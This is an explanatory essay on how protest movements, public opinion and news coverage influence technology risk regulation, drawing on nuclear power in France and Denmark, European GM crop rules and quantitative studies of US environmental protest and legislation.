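# How social movements and media attention shape technology risk regulation

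## What does it mean to say that public pressure shaped a rule?

Governments restrict some risky technologies tightly and leave others almost alone, and social scientists disagree about how much of the difference comes from protest, public opinion and the press. Nuclear power in France and Denmark illustrates why. In 1974, as the previous autumn's oil embargo kept pushing up fuel prices, planners in both countries wanted reactors. *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (Koopmans and Duyvendak, 1995) compares the plans of eight European countries with the results. France planned to get 68% of its electricity from nuclear plants and was getting 70% by 1988, while Denmark planned to get 23% and got none.

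Both the Danes and the French protested against nuclear power, and anyone forecasting from crowds and surveys in 1978 could easily have expected France, rather than Denmark, to reject it. Tens of thousands turned out at French sites, and a demonstrator died at Creys-Malville in 1977. *A New Nuclear Plan for France* recounts that opponents attacked the home of the head of EDF, the state electricity company. According to Koopmans and Duyvendak, no anti-nuclear movement in Europe was mobilising more people at the time. In a Europe-wide survey in 1978, French people who found the risks unacceptable outnumbered those who found nuclear power worthwhile by two points, while in Denmark supporters led by three. Danish polls taken after about 50,000 people marched that August found 53% for a non-nuclear future and 32% for nuclear energy, according to the Environment & Society Portal. Wording probably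 accounts for some of the difference between the surveys.

The claim that "public pressure kept reactors out of Denmark" may well be true, but it is hard to check because it doesn't specify what counts as pressure or which decision would have gone differently without it.

### What the words cover

Risk regulation means government rules for preventing or limiting harm from a technology or product, including bans, licences, compulsory tests and duties to disclose information. Europe's regime for genetically modified crops in the early 1990s was typical. A company had to apply for approval to release a new variety, and regulators looked for fairly direct harm to health or the environment from that variety alone. They did not consider whether anybody needed it, as van Zwanenberg explains in *The Unravelling of Technocratic Orthodoxy*. This narrow focus makes it hard to measure what a protest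 achieved, because protesters often want things that a safety rule cannot give them. The Italian parliament, for example, worried about dependence on multinational firms, which the regulators had no power to consider. Many French opponents of nuclear power objected not only to radiation but also to a state that imposed its choices on citizens and the land.

A social movement is sustained collective campaigning by people outside government, through protest, petitions, lawsuits, boycotts or lobbying. The Danish movement against nuclear power grew out of a three-day meeting of young Christians in June 1973. They joined with environmental and peace groups to found the Organisation for Nuclear Information (OOA), choosing a neutral name to widen its appeal (Meyer 2019, *Denmark Short Country Report*). The OOA later introduced the smiling-sun anti-nuclear sticker. Public pressure is a wider term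 that covers protest, public opinion and press attention, but only when officials or firms feel obliged to respond.

People often confuse two aspects of public opinion, preference (which side someone takes) and salience (how much attention the issue gets). Dutch opponents of nuclear power led supporters by 26 points in 1978 and by 27 in 1987, so on those figures preference hardly moved. Yet after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, shortly before a Dutch national election, the right-wing government quickly postponed its decision on two new power stations. Salience had probably risen, with voters who had long disliked reactors suddenly thinking about them.

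Chernobyl was a focusing event, meaning a sudden accident, death or scandal that draws attention to a risk. (Writers on AI often call this a warning shot.) Reactions to the same accident can differ widely between countries. Koopmans and Duyvendak counted protests reported in newspapers and found a surge in Germany, small increases in France and Switzerland, and no change in the Netherlands. German opponents of nuclear power were already mobilized, since a campaign against a reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria had brought out 80,000 people less than a month earlier. Officials also responded differently. In Kehl, on the German bank of the Rhine, children had to keep off the grass and lettuces were left in the ground, while across the bridge, around Strasbourg, the French authorities declared similar lettuces harmless.

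Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage or campaigning on which problems people and officials consider important. On 31 January 1974 the OOA held its first press conference. It objected that under a 1962 law the education minister could license a power station without asking parliament, and it called for three years of reflection. In May parliament postponed the licensing law and took over the decision itself. Nobody had yet decided against reactors, but parliament had taken up the questions of who should decide and how fast.

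Framing means presenting an issue so that one cause, blame or remedy seems the natural one. French supporters of nuclear power presented it as a guarantee of economic independence. The same argument did badly in Denmark, even though imported oil supplied some 88% of the country's energy in 1970. Danish critics replied that the reactors and the enriched uranium would have to be imported too. Opponents' frames also worked in some countries and not in others. French activists coined the word "electrofascism" for the idea that nuclear power would lead to a police state. The idea persuaded few people in France, but in Germany, under the name *Atomstaat*, it became one of the movement's main arguments. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that how well a frame works depends less on the argument than on whether the movement using it has a political chance of winning.

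### The stages of a rule

Public pressure on a rule can be strong at one stage and weak at the next. Officials first put a problem on the agenda. Then somebody drafts a text, a parliament or minister adopts it, and agencies enforce it. Years later, somebody may try to repeal it.

King, Cornwall and Dahlin (2005), in *Winning Woman Suffrage One Step at a Time*, studied state-level bills to give women the vote. Legislators responded to suffragists by bringing the issue forward, but once a bill reached the voting stage, differences in the movement's tactics and organisation mattered less. They attribute this to the stricter rules and larger consequences at each later stage, which exhaust a movement's limited resources and lead legislators to withdraw their support when it starts to count. This reasoning does not depend on the subject, so it could also apply to reactor safety, although that is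 a very different issue from women's suffrage.

Denmark fits this fairly well. The OOA changed the procedure within months, while the ban took eleven years. In 1976, a government led by the Social Democrats put off licensing because the party was divided, public opinion was hostile, and nobody had solved the problem of nuclear waste. Parliament did not exclude nuclear power from the country's energy planning until March 1985. A month later, it released the sites that planners had reserved.

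Public pressure can also change what a rule says more than how regulators apply it. In the late 1990s, when genetically modified crops were a public issue across Europe, environment ministers from several countries refused to support any more approvals until the law changed. They wanted regulators to consider indirect effects, such as changes in farming practice. They also wanted crops to be monitored after approval, and food and feed to be traceable through the supply chain. New legislation in 2001 included all of these demands. According to van Zwanenberg, the European Commission and its advisers then went back to presenting safety assessment as neutral science, much as before, and when the Commission approved more crops in the 2000s, Germany, France, Austria and Italy declared national bans. The statute alone would suggest that the critics won, but the later approvals make that much more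 doubtful.

The choice of measure can change a finding even for one movement and one area of policy. In *Protest and Opportunities*, Kolb points to two studies of whether the American civil rights movement won laws against job discrimination. One counted the legislators sponsoring such bills and found no effect of protest. The other scored how comprehensive the bills were and found a strong effect.

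Public pressure may also push toward repealing a restriction. In June 2026, the Swiss National Council voted to lift the country's ban on new reactors in response to a popular initiative called "Stop the Blackout" (Michel 2026, *Switzerland Can Build Nuclear Power Plants Again*). Belgium had repealed its 2003 nuclear phase-out law in May 2025, the same month Denmark began studying whether to end its own ban (Mondaq, *EU Nuclear*). Denmark is moving cautiously. Its energy ministry rules out conventional plants as irrelevant to the country and is interested only in small modular reactors, which manufacturers would produce in series (Nuclear Engineering International, *Denmark launches SMR study*).

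### Four routes from the public to the rule

Referendums are the most direct route, because a majority's preference becomes policy with hardly anyone in between. In 1990, Swiss voters chose a ten-year halt to new nuclear power stations. Elections work less directly, through politicians' guesses about what voters will punish. The Dutch postponement of 1986 seems to have been based on such a guess.

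A movement can also win allies among politicians. The Danish ban passed when the Social Democrats, then in opposition, joined the Radical Left and two other left-wing parties to narrowly outvote the centre-right government, while activists cheered from the galleries, according to the Associated Press' *Denmark to Exclude Nuclear Power Plants* (1985). But politicians may not act on their support once in power. The French Socialists supported the anti-nuclear movement in opposition, then took office in 1981 and continued their predecessors' nuclear programme almost unaltered, and most of the movement gave up.

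Courts and local permits let opponents stop a single project without winning the national argument. After Chernobyl, the government of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia refused to license a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar. French protesters never stopped the Messmer plan, the national construction programme of 1974, but they did stop plants at Plogoff and Le Pellerin. To limit such opposition, planners often chose places that already had nuclear facilities, or rural areas that were losing population, where the municipality hoped for the money. Lawsuits also have limits. They were the civil rights movement's main tactic in its early years, but Kolb stresses that the judges often lacked independence and that courts cannot carry out their own rulings.

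Finally, firms sometimes change course before the law does. In 1995 Shell abandoned its plan to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, in the Atlantic. The British government had approved the plan, but Greenpeace activists had occupied the buoy and German drivers were boycotting Shell's petrol. An international ban on dumping such structures at sea followed in 1998. Researchers know less about this route than they might. Kolb leaves consumer boycotts out of his theory, and complains that scholars have written at length about successful campaigns, including Brent Spar, and very little about failures. Firms can also hold back even when the law permits them to act. The Swiss utility Axpo has declined to commit to a new reactor, citing political, regulatory and financial risks. It is hard to tell how much of this is fear of protest, because reactors are also expensive, at 5 to 8 billion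 francs per gigawatt by one estimate.

Kolb's own list covers only effects on the state and has five mechanisms, including disruption and international politics. Disruption, such as a sit-in or a blockade, can apply pressure through any of the four routes.

### The competing claims

The boldest claim is that public pressure is necessary, meaning that governments do not restrict a technology that industry and their own planners want unless people outside government force them to. Denmark in early 1974 fits this claim. Elsam, the utility group for the west of the country, had presented its plans for nuclear power, and one minister could have approved them, but the anti-nuclear group OOA obstructed them. The claim is also the easiest to refute, since a few strict rules adopted without a campaign would be enough.

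A more cautious view is that pressure works only under certain conditions. Koopmans and Duyvendak put most weight on the political system a movement faces, including how far the state controls the nuclear industry and whether the left is in government. Meyer stresses the divisions within and between parties in Denmark, where the December 1973 election had just fragmented the party system. This view fits France and Denmark better than the other claims do, but with enough conditions to choose from, a scholar can explain any outcome afterwards. Reviewing two decades of such research, Kolb concluded that "we only know for sure that some political opportunities matter sometimes".

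Perhaps public pressure determines when a rule is made, while others determine its content. The European crop law of 2001 is an apparent counterexample because its text included the critics' demands, but Danish and Austrian officials had raised one of those demands, attention to indirect effects, years before the outcry. In the early 1990s, they objected that a herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape might lead farmers to spray more. The outcry seems to have given ministers the opportunity to insist on that demand.

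The last possibility is that pressure is incidental, and that experts, officials and firms would have reached much the same decision without it. Britain is hard to explain by protest, because it also built far fewer reactors than it had planned even though its anti-nuclear movement was very weak, and many of the delays came from problems inside the industry. Koopmans and Duyvendak accept that Britain is an exception, but find it plausible that most of the other governments would have built roughly what they intended without opposition. Kolb notes that some scholars doubt this, because earlier studies paid too little attention to how protest was supposed to have produced the cuts.

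Polls do not settle whether public pressure shaped a rule, because opinion may follow a decision as well as cause it. By 1987 Danish opponents of nuclear power led by 49 points, while in France supporters had moved ahead by three. Koopmans and Duyvendak interpret these figures as people adjusting to what had already happened in their countries. That can hardly be the full explanation for Denmark if Meyer is right that hostile opinion helped cause the delay of 1976. But because opinion may have adjusted after the vote, the Danish majority of 1987 is poor evidence for why parliament voted as it did in 1985.

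## How does news coverage make a technical risk a political issue?

Public opinion can follow the news, just as it can follow a government's decision. Few people see inside a reactor or test a field of oilseed rape, so most of what the public knows about such risks is second-hand. Since the late 1960s, researchers have offered several accounts of what news coverage does. In some accounts it affects how much people think about a risk, in others which side they take, and in one which officials handle the problem.

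### What people think about

The first empirical study of agenda-setting took place in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), describe drawing names at random from the voter lists of five precincts and interviewing 100 people who had not yet definitely decided how to vote, since these seemed the most open to influence. They asked each person to name the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying. Meanwhile, they measured how prominent each issue was in the news that reached the town from four local newspapers, the *New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek* and the evening bulletins of NBC and CBS.

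McCombs and Shaw found that voters' priorities matched the press's almost exactly. The correlation between press emphasis and voters' concerns was 0.967 for major stories, such as a front-page lead or a television item of 45 seconds or more, and 0.979 for minor stories (1 would be a perfect match). They took their hypothesis from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who thought the press often failed to change people's opinions but was "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

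McCombs and Shaw acknowledge that the correlations do not prove that news coverage shaped voters' concerns. Voters and editors might both have been reacting to the same events, or editors might have been printing what readers already cared about. They reply that voters had no other way to follow a national campaign from day to day, and that earlier studies had found journalists and readers disagreeing sharply about what counts as news. They also checked whether people were only absorbing news about the candidate they leaned towards. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters' concerns were closer to the news as a whole than to the news about their own side. But the tables list only five issues, from foreign policy to civil rights, and a near-perfect correlation is much more likely to arise by chance with five points than with fifty. The study also compares the whole town with the whole press, so it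 cannot show that any one voter worried about an issue because of what he or she had read.

In *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) arranged for news outlets to publish stories under a randomised design, so that outside events could not explain what followed. When three outlets wrote about a major policy topic, discussion of it on social media rose by more than 62%, according to the Harvard Gazette (2017). This is good evidence that coverage increases public discussion, but it does not show that the discussion leads to changes in the law.

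News coverage may influence opinion more on technical risks than on issues such as inflation, which people notice in the shops. Zucker (1978), in *The Variable Nature of News Media Influence*, argued that the news sways opinion most on issues that people experience less directly and that have not been prominent for long, and found this pattern in American network television's influence on national opinion. A new technology with an invisible hazard meets both conditions.

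### Whether more coverage means more opposition

In the early 1980s the sociologist Allan Mazur argued that opposition to a technology rises with the amount of coverage it gets, even if the stories are balanced. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which drew on his work, suggests several reasons. Repeated stories revive memories of past accidents and make new ones easier to imagine. Experts who argue in public leave people doubting that anyone understands the hazard. A reassuring quotation may not cancel out a frightening one in the same article because, as the physicist Alvin Weinberg put it, it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

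The evidence for Mazur's hypothesis, that more news coverage of a technology increases public opposition to it, is weaker than the number of citations suggests. Gutteling (2005), in *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media*, points out that Mazur measured public reaction only indirectly, for example by the size of demonstrations or the number of threatening letters in a given year, and looked for years when these rose together with coverage. But a big demonstration is itself news, so opposition may have produced the coverage. For about twenty years, authors cited the hypothesis without publishing new data on it. Gutteling then tested it with data from an international biotechnology project that covered both press content and public reactions, and the results did not support it.

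One failed test on one technology does not disprove the hypothesis, but the uneven protest after Chernobyl also fits it badly, unless the Dutch press covered the accident far less than the German press did. On present evidence, it is safer to say that heavy coverage makes people think about a technology, and what they conclude depends on other factors.

### Why the attention fades

In *Up and down with ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that American public attention rarely stays on one domestic issue for long. It rises and falls in a five-stage pattern he called the issue-attention cycle.

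In the pre-problem stage, conditions are already bad, and usually worse than they will be once the public notices, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. The next stage, "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", begins when a dramatic series of events frightens people, who are also confident that the country can fix the problem fairly soon. Downs attributed this confidence to American optimism and to pressure on politicians to claim that every problem has a solution.

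In the third stage, people realise what they would have to give up to solve the problem. Smog, for example, comes largely from cars, and millions of Americans valued the mobility that cars gave them. In the fourth stage, public interest gradually declines as some people get discouraged, some avoid the subject because they find it threatening, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually in its second stage and seems newer. The last stage is a long period of little attention, with occasional revivals of interest. The issue does not return to where it started, because the agencies and programmes that officials created at the height of public interest almost always survive. The Office of Economic Opportunity outlasted the public's interest in poverty.

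If Downs is right, supporters of a strict rule have their best chance in the second stage, before most people have considered its costs. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested the idea on American federal organisations and found that their activity peaked during or immediately after the peak of public concern. Thingfinder's blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) adds that in Gallup's surveys of the country's most important problem, economic conditions are a constant worry, while concern about nearly all other issues rises and fades.

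Downs expected only some problems to go through the issue-attention cycle. These problems typically harm a minority, usually under 15% of the population, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting in themselves, or no longer are. Many technological risks fit that description between accidents. But Downs allowed the stages to vary in length, which makes the cycle very hard to refute. Someone could call Denmark's long campaign against nuclear power either a slow cycle or an issue that never went through one.

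### Amplified and muted risks

Downs asked how long attention lasts, while Kasperson and colleagues asked why some hazards get attention and others, which experts often rate as worse, do not. They borrowed the term "amplification" from communications theory, where it covers both strengthening and weakening a signal. Information about a hazard passes through "stations", which include the scientists who assess it, the agency that manages it, the news media, campaign groups, and friends and neighbours. People at each station interpret the information, attach their own values to it, and pass on only part of it. The public's response then has further effects, such as lost sales, higher insurance costs or stricter regulation, and people react to those in turn.

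The accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania in 1979 is their main example of amplification. They wrote that the radioactivity released was unlikely to kill anyone, but that few accidents in American history had cost society as much. It led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and more opposition to nuclear power. During the accident, reports that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days frightened people around the world. A train wreck may kill many people without causing much wider alarm, because the public thinks it understands trains, whereas a small accident in an unfamiliar system such as a reactor suggests that the operators are not in control and that worse may follow.

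Indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, is one of their examples of the opposite, a well-documented and significant hazard in which the public took little interest. They do not explain why, but they say that the costs of an event often depend on whether people can blame somebody for it, and there is hardly anyone to blame for radon.

Coverage of a risk can be distorted before any journalist is involved. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain, when the public was intensely concerned about chemicals in food and groundwater. The agency concentrated on those two routes, although it knew emissions from leaded petrol were also a significant source of exposure. So from the start, reporters and politicians heard about the cancer risks from food and water, but not about those from air.

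The framework's weakness is that it can accommodate any public reaction, since it can attribute alarm to stations amplifying the risk and calm to stations muting it. Kasperson and colleagues called their work "fledgling" and left open whether a full theory could ever predict reactions to a new risk. Twenty-four years later, Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, was still describing it as a conceptual framework. HSE's *Social amplification of risk* (2001), a study of British newspaper and television reporting of risk in the first half of 1999 that Britain's Health and Safety Executive helped to fund, concludes that the framework raises useful questions but does not give a full account of what the media do. People in the study actively combined the news with personal experience and other knowledge.

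Some findings suggest regularities that a better theory could use. An analysis of 128 hazard events, also titled *Social amplification of risk*, concluded that amplification substantially affects the social and economic damage, but that the effect seems to vary systematically with the characteristics of the hazard. In experiments by Jagiello and Hills (2018), messages about risks became amplified as people passed them to one another, so amplification may not need the press at every step.

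### How American nuclear power lost its protectors

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied what happens inside government when a technology's image changes. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their 1993 book, they recall that in 1955 Americans expected nuclear electricity to be "too cheap to meter". Two decades later, Americans were just as firmly convinced that it was dangerous and somehow devious.

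In its early years, nuclear power was a policy monopoly, in which a small group of officials and interest groups controls an issue, supported by an idea that justifies leaving it to them. In Congress, a single committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, dominated nuclear policy. Cairney's (2011) textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium* explains that members of such a group keep outsiders away by presenting the problem as largely solved, dull, or too technical for anyone else. Public enthusiasm for a new technology helps its promoters build these monopolies, which is another difficulty for Mazur, since attention evidently does not always hurt a technology.

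Baumgartner and Jones tracked the change using the *Readers' Guide*, an index of magazine articles, for press attention and congressional hearings for official attention (Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson, *Studying Policy Dynamics*). They argue that every policy has competing images, favourable and critical, but that the public tends to attend to only one at a time. As the critical image of nuclear power became dominant, other committees, whose members had less reason to protect the industry, began holding hearings on it. Hearings gave reporters more critical material, and critical stories gave more politicians a reason to get involved. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977. By Baumgartner and Jones's dates, nuclear power's image had already turned negative by the mid-1970s, so Three Mile Island cannot have started the process, though it probably reinforced it.

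They call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, after the theory in evolutionary biology. Policy stays much the same for decades and then changes a great deal in a short time. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, explain the long stable periods by negative feedback, which works like a thermostat. When one interest gains ground, its rivals mobilise and push back. Officials also cannot attend to everything, so they leave most subjects to specialists. Under positive feedback, by contrast, each change makes the next more likely, as when investors buy a share because its price is rising. Politicians notice that people are worried about something and talk about it, which makes people more worried. (The "availability cascade" is a similar idea about risk.)

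This account explains the collapse of a policy monopoly afterwards better than it predicts one. Baumgartner and Jones say that the two kinds of feedback do not operate on the same issue at the same time, but it is hard to tell which is operating until policy has either changed or not. Their cases also include several industries that had already lost ground, such as pesticides and tobacco, so a fair test would need monopolies that survived years of bad press. The theory also assumes that critics can take an issue to another body with the power to act. The United States has many such bodies, including committees, courts and state governments, and tobacco's opponents made their breakthrough with legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted. Critics in a more centralised country may get just as much coverage but find no other body that can act.

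### What coverage cannot do alone

News coverage may affect officials more than it affects the public. The National Association of Science Writers' *Setting The Agenda On Global Warming* reviews a study that offers good evidence for this, and suggests that politicians may be the most important audience for the news. In *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, Walgrave, Vliegenthart and colleagues (2017) compared press coverage with US congressional hearings and found that coverage affects hearings differently during a media storm, a sudden burst of very heavy reporting. Stories that accumulate slowly may therefore have less effect than a short burst of coverage.

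For media attention to make a risk a political issue, somebody has to turn it into a demand. The documentary *Gasland* attacked hydraulic fracturing, which breaks up underground rock to release gas. Vasi, Walker and colleagues, in *No Fracking Way!*, studied the film's effects in the United States between 2010 and 2013 and found that it increased internet searches and newspaper coverage. Local screenings also helped opponents mobilise, which contributed to local moratoria on drilling.

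Journalists can influence the choice of remedy to some extent, because they decide which aspects of a problem to stress. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, note that the field has expanded from the prominence of issues to the prominence of their attributes, which brings it close to the study of framing. But legislators can agree almost completely about a problem and still disagree about the remedy. Baumgartner and Jones point to drug abuse and child abuse, which have long had a bad image and which no politician can respectably defend. Policies on them have still ranged from education to treatment to criminal punishment.

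## How can researchers tell whether a protest movement caused a rule?

Even when a government adopts a rule that campaigners demanded, the campaign may have had little to do with the decision. Researchers can't observe the same country in the same years without the movement, so they rely on imperfect comparisons, such as with a quieter year, a similar country, or a county where rain kept the marchers at home. Much of the disagreement about what protest achieves is about how good these comparisons are.

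An accident can produce both the protest and the rule. American anti-nuclear protest peaked just after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, and regulators also tightened reactor rules afterwards. A chart of protest and regulation would look much the same whether regulators were responding to the crowds or to the accident. Public opinion creates a similar problem, because a country turning against a technology will probably have both more demonstrators and more politicians willing to restrict it. The sociologist Paul Burstein has argued that when researchers account for public opinion, the apparent effect of protest on policy shrinks or disappears. But *Where and How Do Movements Matter?*, by Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy, reports that a later review by Burstein and April Linton found no evidence that accounting for public opinion reduces the apparent influence of movement organisations.

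The choice of cases can also mislead. Kolb notes that comparisons of anti-nuclear movements repeatedly use France, Germany, Sweden and the United States, where protest was strong, and rarely include Belgium, Canada or Japan, where it was weak. Researchers who study only strong movements cannot tell whether strength makes a difference. The same comparisons also leave out Denmark, Ireland and Luxembourg, where by his account the movement prevented nuclear plants altogether. Small samples make this worse, since a researcher comparing four countries cannot separate six plausible causes. Kolb responded by comparing eighteen countries.

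Studies also measure different things, as with the two counts of job discrimination bills that led to opposite conclusions about the civil rights movement. David Meyer and Debra Minkoff judged that movement by the yearly budget of one body, the Commission on Civil Rights. They tested twelve features of the political situation that might have helped the movement and found that only two were related to the budget. Kolb objects that they never considered whether the budget was a poor measure.

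### When the decision changes the protest

Decisions can also cause protest. Piazza and Perretti (2019), in *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism*, looked for this around American nuclear plants between 1960 and 1995. Utilities had planned 237 reactors and cancelled 108. Piazza and Perretti matched each reactor to the counties within 100 miles and counted the anti-nuclear protests in each county, using the 341 protests the *New York Times* reported over the period. They included a county only after a utility had proposed a reactor nearby, which left 2,025 counties.

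Each additional reactor under development nearby was associated with 18% more anti-nuclear protest in a county, each completed reactor with 14% less, and each cancelled reactor with 27% more. Piazza and Perretti argue that a victory encourages activists and brings in recruits, while a defeat persuades people to give up or move on to something else. Protests on other subjects rose by about 2% for each completed reactor.

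Events in New England fit this explanation. In 1974 a farmer named Sam Lovejoy sabotaged the weather tower at the site of a planned plant in Montague, Massachusetts, and the utility postponed the plant indefinitely the next year. In 1976 Lovejoy and others founded the Clamshell Alliance to oppose a plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, where police arrested more than 1,400 people in 1977. Activists then turned to two nearby plants that had been running without controversy.

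Utilities did not cancel reactors at random, so a shared cause could also explain these figures. A county with a stubborn local movement might have had both a cancellation and a lot of protest afterwards. Piazza and Perretti account for earlier protest in each county and for national trends, which reduces the problem without removing it. They also treat every cancellation as a victory for activists, although rising costs and the economic slowdown ended many projects. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that protest came first in places with many protests and many cancelled reactors. If completed reactors discourage protest, places with a lot of nuclear power will tend to be quiet even if protest never stopped a plant.

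### Giugni's three models

One way to establish that protest came before a policy change is to measure protest in one year and policy in the next. Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest?*, did this for the American ecology, anti-nuclear and peace movements from 1975 to 1995. He counted the demonstrations, blockades, occupations and violent actions reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of the *New York Times*. To measure policy, he used the Environmental Protection Agency's share of the federal budget, the share of state budgets spent on the environment, nuclear power's share of electricity, the number of construction permits for nuclear plants, and defence's share of federal spending.

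Giugni tested three models of how protest might affect policy. In the direct-effect model, protest changes policy without outside help. In the indirect-effect model, protest wins over politicians or the public, who then change policy. In the joint-effect model, protest changes policy only when it coincides with political allies, favourable public opinion, or both. He measured allies by the Democrats' share of seats in Congress and by politicians' public statements in favour of each cause.

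He found no direct effect in the direction any movement wanted. The only significant result was that defence spending rose faster after years with more peace protests. President Reagan's military build-up had provoked many of those protests and was also increasing the budget.

The indirect-effect model did no better. It requires protest to change public opinion or politicians' positions, and that change to then affect policy, but no movement showed both links. Politicians made more statements in favour of peace after years with many peace protests, but defence spending did not then fall. Environmental spending rose faster when Democrats held more seats, but politicians' support did not increase after environmental protest. Protest did not shift public opinion on any of the three subjects.

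To test the joint-effect model, Giugni multiplied the number of protests by the measures of support and checked whether the product predicted the next year's change in policy. Environmental protest combined with supportive politicians and favourable public opinion was linked to a rise in the Environmental Protection Agency's share of the budget (coefficient 0.66). Anti-nuclear protest combined with public opposition to new plants was linked to lower growth in nuclear output (coefficient -0.49). The coefficients are standardised, so -0.49 means that when the combined measure was one standard deviation above its average, the next year's change in nuclear output was about half a standard deviation below its average. The environmental result is statistically significant at the 1% level, but the nuclear result is significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard that Giugni allowed because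 his series were short.

He concluded that movements have "little, if any, impact on public policy", and that any impact they do have depends on outside support. He also replaced protest with campaign donations and with the membership of movement organisations, and neither was related to policy, though larger memberships went with more friendly statements from politicians.

### How strong is the joint-effect result?

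Giugni had only 16 to 20 yearly observations for each of these tests. Six of the 25 joint-effect coefficients he reported are significant at the 10% level. If no relationship existed, two or three would reach that level by chance, and six or more would do so only about 3% of the time if the tests were independent. That looks encouraging for the joint-effect model.

But the tests overlap. Three of the six concern nuclear output and multiply the same list of protests by some version of the same opinion poll, so they amount to one finding. A fourth is the rise in defence spending, which is in the wrong direction. The remaining two concern the Environmental Protection Agency's budget. Anti-nuclear protest was not significantly related to construction permits in any version, although permits are closer to a government decision than output is.

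The nuclear finding is probably the weaker of the two that remain, because Giugni's combined measure mostly follows the number of protests, and above all the spike around Three Mile Island. He multiplied the number of anti-nuclear protests, which ranged from 0 to 73 a year and averaged about 8, by public opposition to new plants, which only moved between 30% and 63%. The accident also reduced the operation of reactors, as Kasperson and colleagues noted, so it could explain both the protest and the fall in output. Giugni included no other causes in his models, and left out the separate effects of protest and opinion when he tested them together. He acknowledges that this may bias the results.

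The one-year gap between protests and reactor output is also doubtful, because reactors take years to build and this year's output mostly reflects decisions that utilities made long before last year's protests. Giugni mentions in a footnote that he tried shorter and longer gaps and that one year "produced the best results". Choosing the gap by its results makes it more likely that a coincidence will be mistaken for an effect.

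The null results are no more secure, because a study with 20 observations could easily miss a moderate effect. The direct coefficient for anti-nuclear protest and nuclear output was -0.31, which is the direction activists wanted and could well have been statistically significant in a longer series. Giugni also notes that a movement may see preserving the status quo as a success, which his measures of change would miss.

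### The same movements, sorted another way

In *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, Giugni and Yamasaki (2009) reanalysed data on the same three movements in Italy, Switzerland and the United States. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that precede an outcome rather than average effects. They picked 30 periods in which protest was clearly above or below normal and scored each 1 or 0 for strong protest, favourable opinion and political allies. They also recorded whether policy changed within two years, or within five for nuclear power.

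They conclude that protest alone never triggers policy change, and that the reanalysis largely confirms the joint-effect model. Their tables support this less well than they suggest. In the analysis by movement, they scored Switzerland in 1985–86 and the United States in 1987–90 as having strong environmental protest, unfavourable opinion and weak allies, yet policy changed in both. Swiss and American anti-nuclear protesters in 1977–79 had favourable opinion and allies, but policy did not change. The American case is a particular problem because Giugni's earlier nuclear result rests on the same wave of protest.

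In Italy, strong protest and hostile public opinion after Chernobyl led to a halt in nuclear development, even though few parties had opposed it before the accident. But protest was not always necessary. When Switzerland voted for a ten-year halt in 1990, the movement had largely worn itself out, though it had the support of public opinion and about a quarter of the seats in parliament.

The scoring strongly affects these results. In 1987–90, about 58% of Americans said the government spent too little on the environment. Giugni and Yamasaki scored this as unfavourable opinion when comparing movements, where their cut-off was 63%, but as favourable when comparing countries, where their American cut-off was 48%. On the second scoring, the American case no longer shows protest working alone. They also report that change in Italy required protest, opinion and allies together. That finding depends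 on giving the anti-nuclear movement of 1986 a 1 for allies, although its raw score of 94.5 is well below their Italian cut-off of 121 and they scored the same case 0 when comparing movements.

### Counting laws instead of budgets

Jon Agnone, then a doctoral student in sociology, reached a more favourable conclusion about protest. He analysed 406 pro-environmental bills that Congress passed between 1960 and 1994, according to a University of Washington news release. Each protest in a given year raised the number of bills passed by about 2.2%. Politics had much larger effects. A bill was 75% more likely to pass when Democrats controlled both houses, and Congress was over 200% more likely to pass one in an election year.

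The estimate was lower when Agnone published the work in 2007, using data up to 1998. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) reports that, in this version, each protest covered in the *New York Times* raised the likelihood of legislation by 1.2%. The fund supports climate activism, so it has an interest in this result, but the figure is modest.

Agnone argued that protest amplifies public opinion. Most people tell pollsters that they favour protecting the environment, but politicians can safely ignore them until protest draws attention to the subject. Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters (2020) compare this argument with Giugni's joint-effect model. In both accounts, protest and opinion have more effect together, but the accounts differ over whether protest has any effect by itself, as Agnone found it does.

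Other researchers using similar American data mostly disagree. Olzak and Soule (2009), in *Cross-Cutting Influences of Environmental Protest and Legislation*, found that protest had no direct effect on the passage of environmental laws between 1961 and 1990. *Friends or Foes* follows more than 12,000 environmental bills from 1973 to 1996. Bills passed faster when there were more environmental lobbying organisations, but protest by a sponsor's constituents made no difference.

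The best explanation for the disagreement may be that a movement's influence depends on the stage of the legislative process. Johnson and colleagues, including Agnone, found that the environmental movement increased the number of congressional hearings on its issues but had no direct effect on the number of laws. More hearings did go with more laws, so the movement may have influenced legislation indirectly. Similarly, suffragists had the most influence on state legislatures before a bill came to a vote. A German study summarised by the Climate Emergency Fund also fits this explanation. It found that legislators whose districts had more Fridays for Future protests posted more about the climate on Facebook and took a larger part in climate debates.

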